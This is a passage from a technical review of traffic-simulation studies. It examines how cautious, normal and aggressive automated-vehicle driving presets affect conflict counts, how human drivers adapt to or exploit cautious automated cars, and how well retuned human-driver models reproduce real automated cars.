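The table shows these results alongside those of two simulations that used one driving style for all their automated cars, Andreotti and colleagues' in Gothenburg and Miqdady and colleagues' in Granada. All results are compared with traffic that has no automated vehicles.

| Study | Site and traffic | Automated share | TTC threshold | Conflicts compared with no automation |
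|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azam and colleagues | Invented intersection, 1,000 vehicles/h | 100% | 1.5 s | Cautious down (26 against 32), normal up (38), aggressive up (51) |
| Azam and colleagues | Same, 4,000 vehicles/h | 100% | 1.5 s | Cautious up (558 against 363), normal down (198), aggressive down (183) |
| Arshad and colleagues | Dubai interchange, 5,227 vehicles/h | 100% of cars | 1.5 s | All three up |
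| Arshad and colleagues | Same | 100% of cars | 1.0 s for automated followers, 1.5 s for others | Cautious up (1,491 against 881), normal down (646), aggressive down (453) |
| Albdairi and colleagues | Ankara intersection, 5,386 vehicles/h, first layout | 25% | Not stated | Cautious down (102 against 107), normal down (74), aggressive down (95) |
| Albdairi and colleagues | Same | 100% | Not stated | Cautious up (123), normal down (86), aggressive up (125) |
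| Albdairi and colleagues | Same, extra lanes and few lane changes | 100% | Not stated | Cautious down (8 against 29), normal down (10), aggressive down (20) |
| Dinar and colleagues | Munich corridor, three traffic levels | 0 to 100% | 0.75 and 1.5 s | Trend turns at 50 to 60%; no counts by preset |
| *Comparing Dynamic Traffic Flow* | Jakarta toll road | 10 to 100% | None | No conflict count |
| Sekadakis and colleagues | Five European shuttle sites | Shuttles only | Not stated | Up at four sites (27% at Trikala), down 5% at Linköping |
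| Andreotti and colleagues | Gothenburg main roads, one day | 100% of cars | 3.0 s, or any of several other measures | One style: up (221 against 52) |
| Miqdady and colleagues | Granada motorway, off-peak | 100% | 0.75 s for Level 3 and 4 followers, 1.5 s for others | One style: down (192 against 3,251) |

### Why cautious vehicles do badly in heavy traffic

The reversal at Azam and colleagues' intersection follows from how many cars can get through on one green light. The signals run on a 90-second cycle, so each of the four approaches gets about 18 seconds of green if they take turns. At the study's speed of 45 km/h, cautious cars cross the stop line about 2.0 seconds apart, normal ones 1.4 seconds and aggressive ones 1.0 second. Ignoring the time it takes to get moving, 9 cautious cars, 13 normal ones or 17 aggressive ones can pass in each lane during one green. At 4,000 vehicles an hour,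 12 or 13 vehicles arrive in each lane during a cycle.

So the queue of cautious vehicles grows with every cycle, the normal one barely clears, and the aggressive one clears easily. At 3,000 vehicles an hour, about 9 cars arrive in each lane per cycle. That is the most the cautious preset can clear, and Azam and colleagues saw its delays begin to climb at that volume. Below it, every queue clears, and the longer distances that cautious vehicles keep only leave more room.

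A car that misses a green light has to stop more often, and each stop can lead to a rear-end conflict. Azam and colleagues add that cautious vehicles take a long time to merge, so others queue behind them. In Jakarta, the average queue delay rose from 40 seconds with human drivers to 78 seconds when 20% of the vehicles were cautious. Arshad and colleagues also attribute the conflicts of cautious vehicles in Dubai to their frequent stops. The average delay there rose by 90.6% with cautious vehicles and fell by 7.5% with the aggressive preset.

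Longer queues do not always bring more conflicts. In a simulation by Azam and colleagues at 4,000 vehicles an hour, automated vehicles on the normal setting had 49% more delay and 56% longer queues than conventional traffic, but 45% fewer conflicts. Some of that reduction may come from the absence of motorcycles and trucks in the automated traffic.

Traffic volume has a similar effect on vehicles that follow closely. Andreotti and colleagues simulated a whole day in Gothenburg with automated cars that kept a time gap of 0.5 seconds, and recorded conflicts for 1% of the vehicles. The day's total rose from 52 with no automated cars to 221 when all cars were automated. Nearly all of the increase came between 6 and 8 in the morning, when the count rose from 28 to 195. During the other 22 hours, it rose only from 24 to 26. Studies that model only the peak hour, as the Dubai and Ankara studies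 did, therefore measure a setting when its effect is worst, and may not show that it makes little difference for most of the day.

### Lane changes

The cautious preset keeps its full following distance to both neighbours when it changes lanes. At 50 km/h it needs a space of about 49 metres, including its own length, compared with about 21 metres for the normal preset and about 18 for the aggressive one, which has a time gap of 0.6 seconds. In a busy lane a cautious car waits a long time for such a space. If another vehicle moves in ahead of it, the cautious car brakes to restore its following distance, so the car behind has to brake as well.

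The Ankara counts fit this account. In the first layout, lane-change conflicts rose from 27 with human drivers to 42 with a fully cautious fleet, and rear-end conflicts rose from 49 to 80. After Albdairi and colleagues added lanes and barred most lane changes, the cautious fleet had 3 lane-change conflicts and 5 rear-end conflicts. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra lanes.

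An aggressive vehicle changing lanes can force the driver behind to brake at up to 4 m/s², compared with a limit of 3 m/s² under the normal preset. Even so, in the first Ankara layout, aggressive vehicles had between 14 and 29 lane-change conflicts depending on their share, about as many as human drivers or fewer. Their rear-end conflicts rose from 49 to 96. Some of these may have started with a forced merge, because a driver who brakes for a merging car can then come into conflict with the car behind. The counts do not distinguish these cases from ordinary close following.

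The Gothenburg simulations offer better evidence that lane-changing style matters, because Andreotti and colleagues changed that setting alone. Their simulator, SUMO, has a parameter for how early a vehicle starts moving towards the lane it will need. At the initial value of 10, conflicts rose steadily with the share of automated cars. At 5, the total was lowest with half of the cars automated, and at 1, the default, it was lowest with 80%. Automated cars with the same time gap could therefore increase or reduce conflicts, depending on how early they started changing lanes. Andreotti and colleagues suggest that automated vehicles should start lane changes later as their share grows.

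Simulations also varied how hard each vehicle expected the one ahead to brake. With half of the cars automated, conflicts were fewest when each vehicle expected its leader to brake as hard as it would itself. Reducing the comfortable braking of automated cars from 6 to 4 m/s², a gentler setting, increased conflicts. In SUMO's car-following model, this change let a car approach its leader at a higher speed.

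### Less random variation

All three presets remove most of the simulated human driver's wavering, which should reduce conflicts at any time gap. The normal preset is the best test of this because its time gap and accelerations are Wiedemann 99's human defaults. In Ankara, normal vehicles had fewer conflicts than human drivers at every penetration rate in both layouts. At Azam and colleagues' intersection, they had slightly more at 1,000 vehicles an hour but fewer at 2,000 and above. In Dubai, they had fewer at the lower threshold and more at the 1.5-second threshold.

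These comparisons make the presets look slightly better than they are. All three teams modelled human drivers with Wiedemann 74 and automated vehicles with Wiedemann 99, so the formula for following distance changed along with the variation. The automated cars also had a narrower range of desired speeds. In Ankara, their range was 27 to 31 km/h, compared with 20 to 39 km/h for human drivers. A narrower range means fewer cars catch up with slower ones, and a designer could use one with either a cautious or an aggressive time gap.

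Crossing conflicts in Ankara changed most consistently. They fell from 31 with human drivers to 1 when all vehicles were automated and set to cautious or normal, and to none when all were set to aggressive. With the changed layout, they fell from 14 to none under all three presets. Since the presets differ in time gap, acceleration and lane-changing, the improvement probably comes from what they share. However, FHWA found that most simulated crossing conflicts were vehicles passing through each other, so the drop may reflect an improvement in the model's behavior more than in safety.

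Miqdady and colleagues examined speed variation on the Granada motorway. Once Level 3 and 4 vehicles made up more than half of the fleet, more vehicles held a steady speed and the speed differences between leaders and followers narrowed. Smaller speed differences lengthen the time to collision, which reduces conflicts even at the same following distance.

In their Gothenburg simulations, Andreotti and colleagues gave each automated car a slightly different eagerness to change lanes. This reduced conflicts when few cars were automated but made no difference when all of them were. The variation may have helped by making the automated cars more like the human drivers around them.

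### Who is ahead and who is behind

A total count of conflicts combines those between two human-driven vehicles, between two automated vehicles, and between one of each. In the Granada study, Miqdady and colleagues counted each type separately and identified which vehicle was following. They simulated 20 kilometres of motorway with nine fleets, ranging from all human-driven to all Level 4. The automated vehicles drove cautiously in every simulation, so the results show how conflicts differ by the types of vehicle involved, but not how changing the aggressiveness setting affects them.

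Total conflicts fell from 3,251 with all human drivers to 1,675 when half of the vehicles had some automation, and to 192 when all were Level 4. Part of the drop comes from the lower threshold for counting a conflict when the following vehicle was Level 3 or 4, which was 0.75 seconds instead of 1.5. The threshold was always 1.5 seconds when a human driver was following, so those conflicts can be compared fairly. They made up 62% of the 1,675, or about 1,040. At the all-human fleet's conflict rate, half as many human drivers would have had about 1,630 conflicts as followers, so the actual number was 36% lower.

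Automation reduced conflicts on the motorway overall, but human drivers still had more conflicts when following a highly automated vehicle than when following another human. By Miqdady and colleagues' figures, the conflict rate was 20 to 33% higher behind a Level 3 or 4 vehicle than behind a human driver in the same traffic, after adjusting for how common each pairing was.

An automated vehicle's following distance affects the vehicle behind because it determines how hard the automated vehicle must brake. When the vehicle ahead suddenly slows from 20 to 10 m/s, as in the earlier example, the cautious vehicle has to brake at 1.6 m/s² and the aggressive one, with a time gap of 0.6 seconds, at 3.8 m/s². An automated vehicle that reacts quickly can manage either rate, but a human driver behind the aggressive one has to respond to a car that brakes more than twice as hard. If the vehicle behind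 is also automated, its quick reaction makes up for much of the difference.

Olstam and colleagues gave the all-knowing vehicle a longer time gap behind human drivers, but none of the three junction studies lists this exception. Without it, their aggressive vehicles would follow a human driver at 9.3 metres at 50 km/h, instead of the 13.5 metres given by CoEXist's 2020 values. The shorter distance could explain some of the extra rear-end conflicts in mixed traffic in Ankara, which reached 70 when half of the vehicles were aggressive. It cannot explain the 96 conflicts when all vehicles were aggressive, because there were no human drivers to follow.

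None of the preset studies counts conflicts between automated and human-driven vehicles separately. Azam and colleagues' counts come from unmixed fleets, so they include no such conflicts. In the Dubai and Ankara totals, an increase in conflicts among automated vehicles could hide a decrease in conflicts involving human drivers, or the reverse. The simulated human drivers also behave the same way towards automated and human-driven vehicles, whereas real drivers may adapt.

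### Which findings hold at other sites and thresholds

The effect on traffic flow is the most consistent result. Aggressive vehicles kept traffic moving better than cautious ones in the Dubai, Munich and Jakarta simulations, and at Azam and colleagues' intersection when it was busy. Normal vehicles usually fell in between. The flow result does not depend on a conflict threshold, but all four studies used CoEXist's presets, so they are not independent tests of how automated vehicles will drive.

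Cautious vehicles had the most conflicts in heavy traffic at Azam and colleagues' intersection and in Dubai, and the Dubai result does not depend on the threshold. In the first Ankara layout, they had more conflicts than human drivers at penetration rates of 75% and above. The second layout reversed this without any reduction in traffic, so the result probably depends on whether the road can carry the traffic at the distances cautious vehicles keep. Where it can, the cautious preset had the fewest conflicts, in the second Ankara layout and on the invented intersection at 1,000 and 2,000 vehicles an hour.

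The claim that aggressive vehicles have fewer conflicts than human drivers is much less well supported. It holds on the invented intersection at 2,000 vehicles an hour and above. In Dubai it depends on using the lower threshold. In Ankara, when all vehicles are automated, it fails in the first layout but holds in the second, although the aggressive preset had twice as many conflicts there as the other two presets.

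At low penetration rates, which are closest to present traffic, the differences may be too small to detect. With 25% automation in Ankara, all three presets had fewer conflicts than human drivers in both layouts, but in the second layout the cautious preset had 28 against 29 for human drivers. Albdairi and colleagues do not report how much these counts varied between runs. In Granada, the all-human count had a standard deviation of 647 around its mean of 3,251, about 20%, over 15 runs with identical settings. The aggressive preset's 95 conflicts against 107 in the first Ankara layout differ by only 11%, which could easily be due to random variation between runs.

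## How human drivers respond to cautious and aggressive automated vehicles

Simulated human drivers follow fixed rules that treat automated vehicles like any others. If real people drive differently around automated vehicles, the simulation miscounts conflicts even when it models the automated vehicle perfectly. Even a small difference in following distance can change the count. A human driver with Vissim's default settings keeps 19.5 metres behind the car ahead at 20 m/s. If that car suddenly slows by 12 m/s, the time to collision is 1.6 seconds, just above SSAM's default threshold. For a driver who follows 17% closer, at 16.1 metres, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds, and SSAM counts the same disturbance as a conflict.

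### 160 people in a driving simulator

In an experiment at the University of Padua, Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) varied the share of automated cars on a simulated highway from 0 to 75%. The automated cars drove either cautiously or aggressively, and participants either could or could not tell them apart from the other cars. *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. Each participant drove 12 kilometres of two-lane highway, which took 12 to 15 minutes, and could overtake at will. The simulated human drivers kept an average time gap of 1.33 seconds, with gaps taken from measurements on an Italian highway.

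The researchers measured each participant's average time gap to the car ahead (time headway) and the standard deviation of the speed difference between the two cars, a measure of how unsteadily a person follows. Both were lower than in traffic without automated cars.

| Penetration rate | Time gap, among aggressive cars | Time gap, among cautious cars | Variation in relative speed, either style |
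|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11.1% | −9.9% | −4.5% |
| 50% | −8.6% | −16.6% | −5.2% |
| 75% | −13.2% | −17.3% | −6.2% |

When automated cars made up 50 or 75% of traffic, participants shortened their gap to the car ahead more if the automated cars were cautious than if they were aggressive. At 25%, the two styles had nearly the same effect. Participants' speeds became steadier by the same amount with both styles, whether or not they could recognise the automated cars.

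Drivers who copied cautious cars would have left longer gaps, so imitation does not explain the shorter ones. Two earlier simulator experiments cited by Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues also suggest this. In both, people shortened their own gaps as the share of automated cars rose, although the automated cars kept gaps of at least 2.75 seconds in the experiment by Stange's team and as little as 0.5 seconds in the one by de Zwart's team. In the 160-person experiment, how stressed and how comfortable drivers felt partly accounted for the effect. Drivers may want less room when they feel at ease behind a smooth, predictable car.

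Shorter gaps and steadier speeds have opposite effects on safety. As a rough guide, if closing speeds shrink as much as their variation does, then with 75% cautious cars, a gap 17.3% shorter and a closing speed 6.2% lower raise the required deceleration by about 6% and cut the time to collision by about 12%. With 75% aggressive cars, the changes are about 1% and 7%. Steadier driving therefore offsets most of the effect of shorter gaps if analysts count hard braking, but much less of it if they count short times to collision.

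The participants were 25.7 years old on average and nobody could get hurt. Fifteen minutes is also too short to show much about how a commuter will drive after meeting automated cars every day for a year.

### The measured drivers in Vissim

Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues then used the recorded drives to fit all ten Wiedemann 99 settings for human drivers, with CC1 as a distribution. They modelled the automated cars with Vissim's adaptive cruise control model. The aggressive car kept a time gap of 1 second, the shortest setting that many commercial systems offer. The cautious car kept a gap of 3 seconds, the longest that users prefer. They simulated each combination of style and penetration rate ten times, in traffic close to the road's capacity.

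As the automated share rose, the simulated human drivers followed more closely and braked less hard, and their braking softened most among cautious cars. The automated cars' style affected lane changing far more than following or braking. Human drivers changed lanes more often among cautious cars and less often among aggressive ones, a difference of 0.9 standard deviations when 25% of vehicles were automated and 2.3 when 75% were. The 3-second spaces in front of cautious cars gave human drivers room to change lanes, and they adjusted their speed again with each change.

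Saljoqi and colleagues did not count conflicts in their simulation, so it does not show how much conflict estimates would change. Softer braking should reduce the number of conflicts, while closer following and extra lane changes should increase it. They could have estimated the net effect by running the same vehicle trajectories through SSAM.

The simulation also leaves out most of what the experiment measured. The paper gives the human drivers one set of fitted values and acknowledges that the model omits deliberate changes due to trust or emotion. The simulated drivers behave differently at 75% penetration only because the traffic around them is different, which makes the result useful as a control. In Vissim at 50% penetration, the automated cars' style made no detectable difference to human time gaps across more than 100,000 observations. In the driving simulator, people's gaps shrank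 by 16.6% among cautious cars and 8.6% among aggressive ones. Unless the two sets of automated cars differed in some other way, most of the difference between those reductions came from how people judged the cars, which the Wiedemann model does not represent.

Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency*, used a driving simulator to study which gaps human drivers accept at a T-intersection with a priority road. They varied how defensively the automated vehicles drove and whether people could recognise them, then examined how the changes in gap acceptance affected traffic. They measured efficiency, so this study does not provide a conflict count either.

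### Which drivers take advantage

*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports that more than 90% of participants in another simulator experiment changed their driving, but not all in the same way. The changes depended on the driving scenario rather than on the time gap between the surrounding vehicles.

In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) asked whether temperament explains which drivers change their behavior around automated vehicles. They used a questionnaire to pick 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. Because of the pandemic, the participants watched videos showing the driver's view and said what they would do. In the first six scenes, they followed either an automated car or a human driver. The automated car was more timid. For instance, it waited three seconds after a light turned green,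 or stopped at a yellow light that the human driver would have run.

Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious behind the automated car than behind the human driver, and their odds of wanting to overtake, change lanes or honk were 5 and 10 times as high, respectively. Defensive drivers showed no significant difference. But the automated car also waited longer in these scenes, for three seconds, and viewers might have been just as impatient with a human who did the same.

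In four further scenes, the automated and human-driven cars moved identically until the video paused. Viewers then had to choose, for example, between turning left across the other car's path and waiting, so any difference in their choices had to come from what they expected the car to do next. Aggressive drivers' odds of choosing the pushy option were 2.6 times as high when the other car was automated as when it was human-driven. The other two groups did not choose it more often against the automated car.

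With only twelve people per group, the experiment is weak evidence that defensive drivers are unaffected. Ma and Zhang also tested whether the three groups responded differently to the type of vehicle, and found no significant difference in either set of scenes. The experiment supports the claim that some drivers take advantage of a vehicle's reputation for caution, but it gives little idea of how many do.

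### Jumping the queue

A driver who knows that a car in a motorway exit queue will always give way can cut in ahead of it. *Modeling Autonomous Vehicle-Targeted Aggressive Merging Behaviors in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Bae, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) simulates this at an exit where a traffic light makes cars queue in the deceleration lane. Aggressive drivers in the simulation stay in the faster lane, pass the queue, and push in ahead of the farthest automated car they can reach. The automated car detects the merge only when the other car starts to cross into its lane, and then has to brake sharply.

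SUMO's ordinary gap settings could not produce merges this forceful, so the team used direct commands to move the merging cars into place. A modeller who adjusts only gap acceptance will therefore not reproduce this behavior.

With 1,200 vehicles an hour in each lane, the queue-jumpers reached the exit significantly faster than everyone else, while the average travel time stayed about the same. Even human drivers whom nobody cut off lost time, because some were queuing behind an automated car that someone else had cut in front of. Sometimes several drivers cut in front of the same automated car and brought it, and everyone behind it, to a complete stop. With 600 vehicles an hour, there was no queue to jump and no clear difference in travel times. Hunter, Guin and colleagues (2022) wrote in an earlier report on the same project, *Development of Tools to Model Driver Behavior*, that such behavior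 could reduce the road's capacity.

Bae and colleagues assumed that human drivers would jump the queue and had no field data to check this. They did not evaluate safety, although they note that a human driver behind a hard-braking automated car might not react in time. Their simulation shows the negative effects of queue-jumping if it were common, but not how common it is. Passengers have offered some anecdotes. Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the cars' cautious style left them open to being cut off, and one remarked that in Wuhan "drivers won't necessarily yield to you".

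### Intersections without signals

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how human and automated drivers work out who goes first. It uses two public datasets of recorded traffic, Waymo's from six American cities and the ride-hailing company Lyft's from Palo Alto, California. The study includes only intersections with a stop sign on every approach, where nobody has priority by default.

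They found 2,609 encounters in which two vehicles passed the same point within 10 seconds of each other and at least one of them changed speed by more than 3 m/s. This definition of a conflict is much looser than SSAM's, and most of these encounters were probably ordinary turn-taking. The table gives the average post-encroachment time, followed by the average of the hardest braking that the second vehicle would have needed at any moment to stop short of the shared point.

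| Encounter | Human after human | Human after automated car | Automated car after human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 4.08 s, 0.53 m/s² | 3.83 s, 0.69 m/s² | 5.33 s, 0.39 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | 3.97 s, 0.58 m/s² | 3.43 s, 0.89 m/s² | 4.73 s, 0.38 m/s² |
| Lyft, crossing | 4.68 s, 0.61 m/s² | 3.85 s, 0.88 m/s² | 7.35 s, 0.65 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | 4.62 s, 0.59 m/s² | 3.33 s, 0.85 m/s² | 7.08 s, 0.54 m/s² |

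Automated cars that went second left a longer time gap than human drivers did, and Lyft's cars left more than seven seconds. Human drivers who went second left a shorter gap behind an automated car than behind another human, and would have had to brake harder to stop. Rahmani and colleagues call this a paradox. The automated cars keep larger margins, but people may brake late because the cars' unfamiliar caution leaves them unsure whether a car is yielding or going.

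The recordings do not establish that reading, because a driver who trusts the automated car to clear the intersection and keeps rolling towards it would produce the same figures. Human drivers went through the crossing point faster behind Lyft's cars than behind other humans (6.4 m/s against 5.9), which looks more like confidence than hesitation. They went through more slowly behind Waymo's cars than behind other humans (6.0 m/s against 6.5). All the braking figures are below 1 m/s², about the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator, so they show a shift in how people take turns and are far from near-collisions.

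*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) shows how a cautious automated car can confuse human drivers. Its model, fitted to drivers' responses at an intersection, predicts their acceleration from the automated car's movements. When the automated car did not yield, people gave way to it. When it yielded, they accelerated early, then braked and waited before accelerating again, so yielding caused an extra stop.

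Post-encroachment times varied less when human drivers merged behind automated cars than when they merged behind other humans, with a spread about half as wide behind Waymo cars and also narrower behind Lyft cars. At crossings with Waymo cars, the spread was nearly the same as between human drivers. But human drivers accelerated more erratically when starting from a standstill behind a Lyft car than behind another human.

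Rahmani and colleagues estimated, moment by moment, which vehicle would reach the conflict point first if both held their speed. Human drivers on course to arrive second went first anyway more often against Lyft's automated cars than against Waymo's. Lyft's cars were more conservative, pulling away gently and leaving the longest time gaps, while Waymo's accelerated much as human drivers do. This is the best field evidence that human drivers push ahead more often against more cautious automated vehicles, but the two fleets also drove in different places, among different drivers.

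### Following and cutting in on real roads

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several field studies that found people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Zhang's team found shorter and less variable time gaps behind automated cars in recorded traffic. In a field test with nine drivers, Mahdinia's team found that the automated car made the traffic behind it more stable. Soni's team, with 18 drivers, found that people accepted smaller gaps around automated cars. In Zhao's field experiments, people changed their behavior only when they could see that the car was automated, and according to Rahmani and colleagues, only those who believed in the technology followed more closely.

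Some of these differences may come from changes in which vehicles people follow rather than in how they drive. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with automated trucks. As the trucks' share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that people spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. People always left more room behind trucks, and the time they spent behind one rose from 8% to 48% of their following time. Their gaps behind any given type of vehicle did not change. Many studies of penetration rate also average over all following time, and such averages can change even if everyone drives the same way.

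Recorded traffic has a similar weakness. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) points out that automated cars' trajectories at different speeds often come from different environments, so apparent differences between vehicle types partly reflect differences between roads. Much of this work relies on Waymo's dataset, but *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) found that it differs from independent recordings of robotaxis in Phoenix in how vehicles start up at intersections.

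The evidence on cutting in is somewhat stronger, because Alhuraish and colleagues compared cut-ins on Waymo cars with cut-ins on nearby human drivers in the same recordings. Drivers accepted gaps about two metres shorter when cutting in on Waymo cars, and the difference remained when the researchers matched the speeds of the cars being cut off (7.5 metres against 9.3). Human drivers left less than 10 metres in 68% of cut-ins on Waymo cars and 52% of cut-ins on other human drivers. Gaps below 5 metres were less common with Waymo cars, at 9% against 14%.

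Alhuraish and colleagues treat the higher speed of these cut-ins as a sign that drivers were exploiting the Waymo cars. The median driver who cut in was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car. But a faster car in front is pulling away, and in 91% of the cases the Waymo car was not closing on it. Such a cut-in becomes dangerous when the driver then slows down. In one case they replay, a car entered 7.6 metres ahead and braked, leaving a gap of 5 metres and 1.1 seconds to collision.

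### Exploitation or calm

These findings fit two accounts of how a cautious automated vehicle affects the people around it. In the first, human drivers exploit its caution and are surprised by it. They should then take smaller gaps around cautious cars than around assertive ones, mostly where they can recognise the car and gain something by pushing in, and they should do so more as they learn that it works. The resulting conflicts would occur mostly at merges, crossings and queues, and the driver who has to brake unexpectedly would often be the human behind the automated car. In the second account, a steady vehicle smooths the traffic behind it. Speed differences and hard braking should then decline as the share of automated vehicles grows, even if nobody can tell which cars are automated, and mainly where vehicles follow one another.

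Both effects appear to be real, but they occur in different manoeuvres. Drivers followed more steadily in the Padua experiment and in several of the field studies, while the smaller gaps and pushing occurred in cut-ins and at intersections. A simulation with fixed human behaviour can reproduce some of the calming, because that effect follows from how vehicles move, but it reproduces the exploitation only if the modeller adds it. Such simulations are therefore likely to make cautious settings look better than they are at merges and crossings.

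In Padua, people followed more closely among aggressive automated cars as well as cautious ones, so it does not follow that designers should make the cars aggressive. At 75% penetration, switching from cautious to aggressive would have recovered only about 4 of the 17 percentage points of lost time gap, and the automated cars would have kept less room themselves. At 50% penetration, the switch would have recovered 8 percentage points.

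It is less clear how this exploitation will develop over the years. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Millard-Ball's game theory argument that taking the gap is always the best move against a car that always yields, which implies that the habit will spread. Chung and colleagues reach the opposite result from 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo data. They classified drivers as cooperative or uncooperative and estimated the payoff to both drivers for each combination. Private advantage conflicted with the common good in only about 4% of cases for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind. When they simulated repeated encounters, cooperation grew at every penetration rate of automated vehicles. However, their payoffs come from people who were still new to automated cars, and they present the work as a method rather than a finding because of errors in the dataset.

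Comparing responses to marked and unmarked automated cars offers a way to tell the two accounts apart. Zhao's drivers responded differently only to cars they could identify, while in Padua speeds grew steadier whether or not people could recognise the automated cars. If drivers need to recognise an automated car to exploit it, but drive more steadily simply because of how it moves, then unmarked cars would keep much of the benefit and be exploited less. Bae and colleagues suggest considering this when deciding whether automated cars should be easy to recognise. Vehicles like Waymo's would be harder to make unrecognisable because they carry their sensors on the roof.

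## Whether a retuned human-driver model can stand for an automated vehicle

The simulated people in these studies do not adapt to automated cars as real people do. The simulated automated cars may be no more realistic, because most studies use Wiedemann's model of a human driver with some parameters changed. Researchers on the CoEXist project, which supplied the parameter values for Vissim's presets, tested how closely such a model can reproduce the driving of a real automated car.

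### Three cars near Helmond

*Technical report on data collection and validation* (Sukennik, Zeidler and van Etten, 2018) describes road tests that the Dutch company TASS International ran over five days from 28 August 2017. Three Toyota Prius cars drove in line on public roads near Helmond, where the speed limits ranged from 50 to 100 km/h. The cars used driving software from TNO, a Dutch research institute, and were at Level 2, so a person supervised each one. A person drove the front car or used its cruise control, and the two cars behind followed automatically. The last car could receive data by radio from the car ahead of it.

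Zeidler and colleagues calculated the gaps between the cars from laser scans and plotted them against speed. They then simulated three cars on a copy of the route in Vissim and adjusted Wiedemann 99 until the simulated plots resembled the real ones.

With the radio link on, the simulated car matched the real one well. The real car kept a fixed standstill distance plus a fixed time gap, which is the rule CC0 + CC1 × speed, and it stayed close to its target. Only at the shortest setting, 0.3 seconds, did the simulated car fall behind when the leader accelerated over a long distance. It then exceeded the leader's speed to catch up, came too close and had to brake. Zeidler and colleagues largely fixed this by letting the simulated car accelerate harder.

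With the radio link between the cars off, the automated car kept close to its intended gap when both cars travelled at the same speed, but not when their speeds differed. It also left especially long gaps when pulling away from a standstill. Zeidler and colleagues concluded that no adjustment of Wiedemann's parameters could realistically reproduce these deviations, and that Vissim would need a new procedure for accelerating and braking. An automated car following a human-driven car always drives without the link, because the human-driven car sends no radio messages.

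The real cars also stopped farther back than simulated ones, which stop 1.5 metres back by default in Vissim. The real cars aimed for about 4 metres with the link and 6 metres without it, while people driving the same cars by hand usually stopped about 3 metres back. The table compares Zeidler and colleagues' fitted settings with the range of Vissim's three presets.

| Setting | Fitted, radio link on | Fitted, radio link off | Cautious to aggressive presets |
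|---|---|---|---|
| CC0, standstill distance | 4 m | 6 m | 1.5 to 1.0 m |
| CC1, time gap | 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 to 0.6 s (0.7 s in CoEXist's 2020 values) |
| CC2 and CC6, variation and distance effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CC3, start of braking | −40 s | −40 s | −10 to −6 s |
| CC4 and CC5, following thresholds | 0 | 0 | ±0.1 m/s |
| CC7, small speed changes | 0.25 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |

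The fitted standstill distance and CC3 both lie well outside the presets' range. With CC3 at −40, a car closing at 10 m/s on a slower leader brakes at only 0.125 m/s², if it detects the leader from far enough away. Under the cautious preset, it brakes four times as hard.

The standstill distance affects how much traffic an intersection can carry. At the intersection that Azam and colleagues simulated, cars with a 6-metre standstill distance and a 1-second time gap would cross the stop line about 1.8 seconds apart. Only nine would get through in each lane per green light, the same number as with the cautious preset, while 12 or 13 arrive at the busiest traffic level. A fleet that drove like the Helmond cars without radio would therefore build up queues in the same scenario where the normal and aggressive presets have fewer conflicts than human drivers. The slow starts, which the retuned model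 leaves out, would lengthen those queues. Zeidler and colleagues warn that their model may overestimate the capacity of intersections.

### What the Helmond test covered

The good fit with the radio link applies to undisturbed following. Zeidler and colleagues analyzed only the stretches of road on which the automation was working, the test driver did not intervene and nobody cut in. The test plan included six runs in which another car overtook or moved into the line, but they named the reaction to cut-ins as the next thing to study. Conflict counts depend mostly on such disturbances, so the retuned model is best supported for undisturbed following, where SSAM would record almost no conflicts.

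Zeidler and colleagues also compared the plots by eye and left measuring the deviations to later work. The recordings did not show whether the radio link was on, so the researchers sorted the stops by the test plan and suspect that some ended up in the wrong group.

Sukennik and colleagues added a second comparison using driving software from the French institute VEDECOM. They connected the software to Vissim and to a program that simulates a vehicle's sensors and mechanics. One automated car then followed an ordinary Vissim car along a five-kilometre, single-lane road. The leader slowed for 20 km/h zones, stopped at signs, waited at traffic lights or sped up. They then replaced the automated car with a car controlled by a retuned Wiedemann 99 model and repeated the runs.

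The retuned car braked and followed much like the VEDECOM car, but it did not reproduce one pattern. The VEDECOM car kept a different distance at the same speed depending on whether it was speeding up or slowing down, so its gap plotted against speed traced a wide ellipse. The retuned car's distance varied over a similar range but did not trace the same ellipse. Sukennik and colleagues considered the result acceptable. The presets' thresholds of ±0.1 m/s for CC4 and CC5 match most of these runs, while the Helmond fit used zero.

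Sukennik and colleagues reached a milder overall verdict than Zeidler and colleagues, although the two papers share an author. Zeidler and colleagues wrote that adjusting parameters could not reproduce the car without radio, while Sukennik and colleagues called this "difficult" and found the general accuracy satisfactory. The papers also describe the same histogram differently. Zeidler and colleagues reported that stopping distances behind a human driver clustered tightly around 6 metres, but Sukennik and colleagues saw notably more variation there than behind an automated car. Both teams included employees of PTV Group, which sells Vissim.

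### Why modellers accept an approximate car

Zeidler and colleagues did not try to copy the Prius exactly. In their view, anyone who needs an exact copy of one automated car can connect its control software to the traffic program. But roads last for decades and nobody knows which technology the cars on them will use, so planners need a model that is roughly right, is easy to adjust to different settings, and gives sensible results for traffic as a whole without access to anyone's algorithm.

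That access is hard to get because manufacturers compete for a leading position and reveal very little about how their cars follow others. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, add that an observer often cannot tell whether a passing car has automation, whether its driver has switched it on, or which mode it is in. A modeller who will accept only the real software may therefore be unable to run a simulation.

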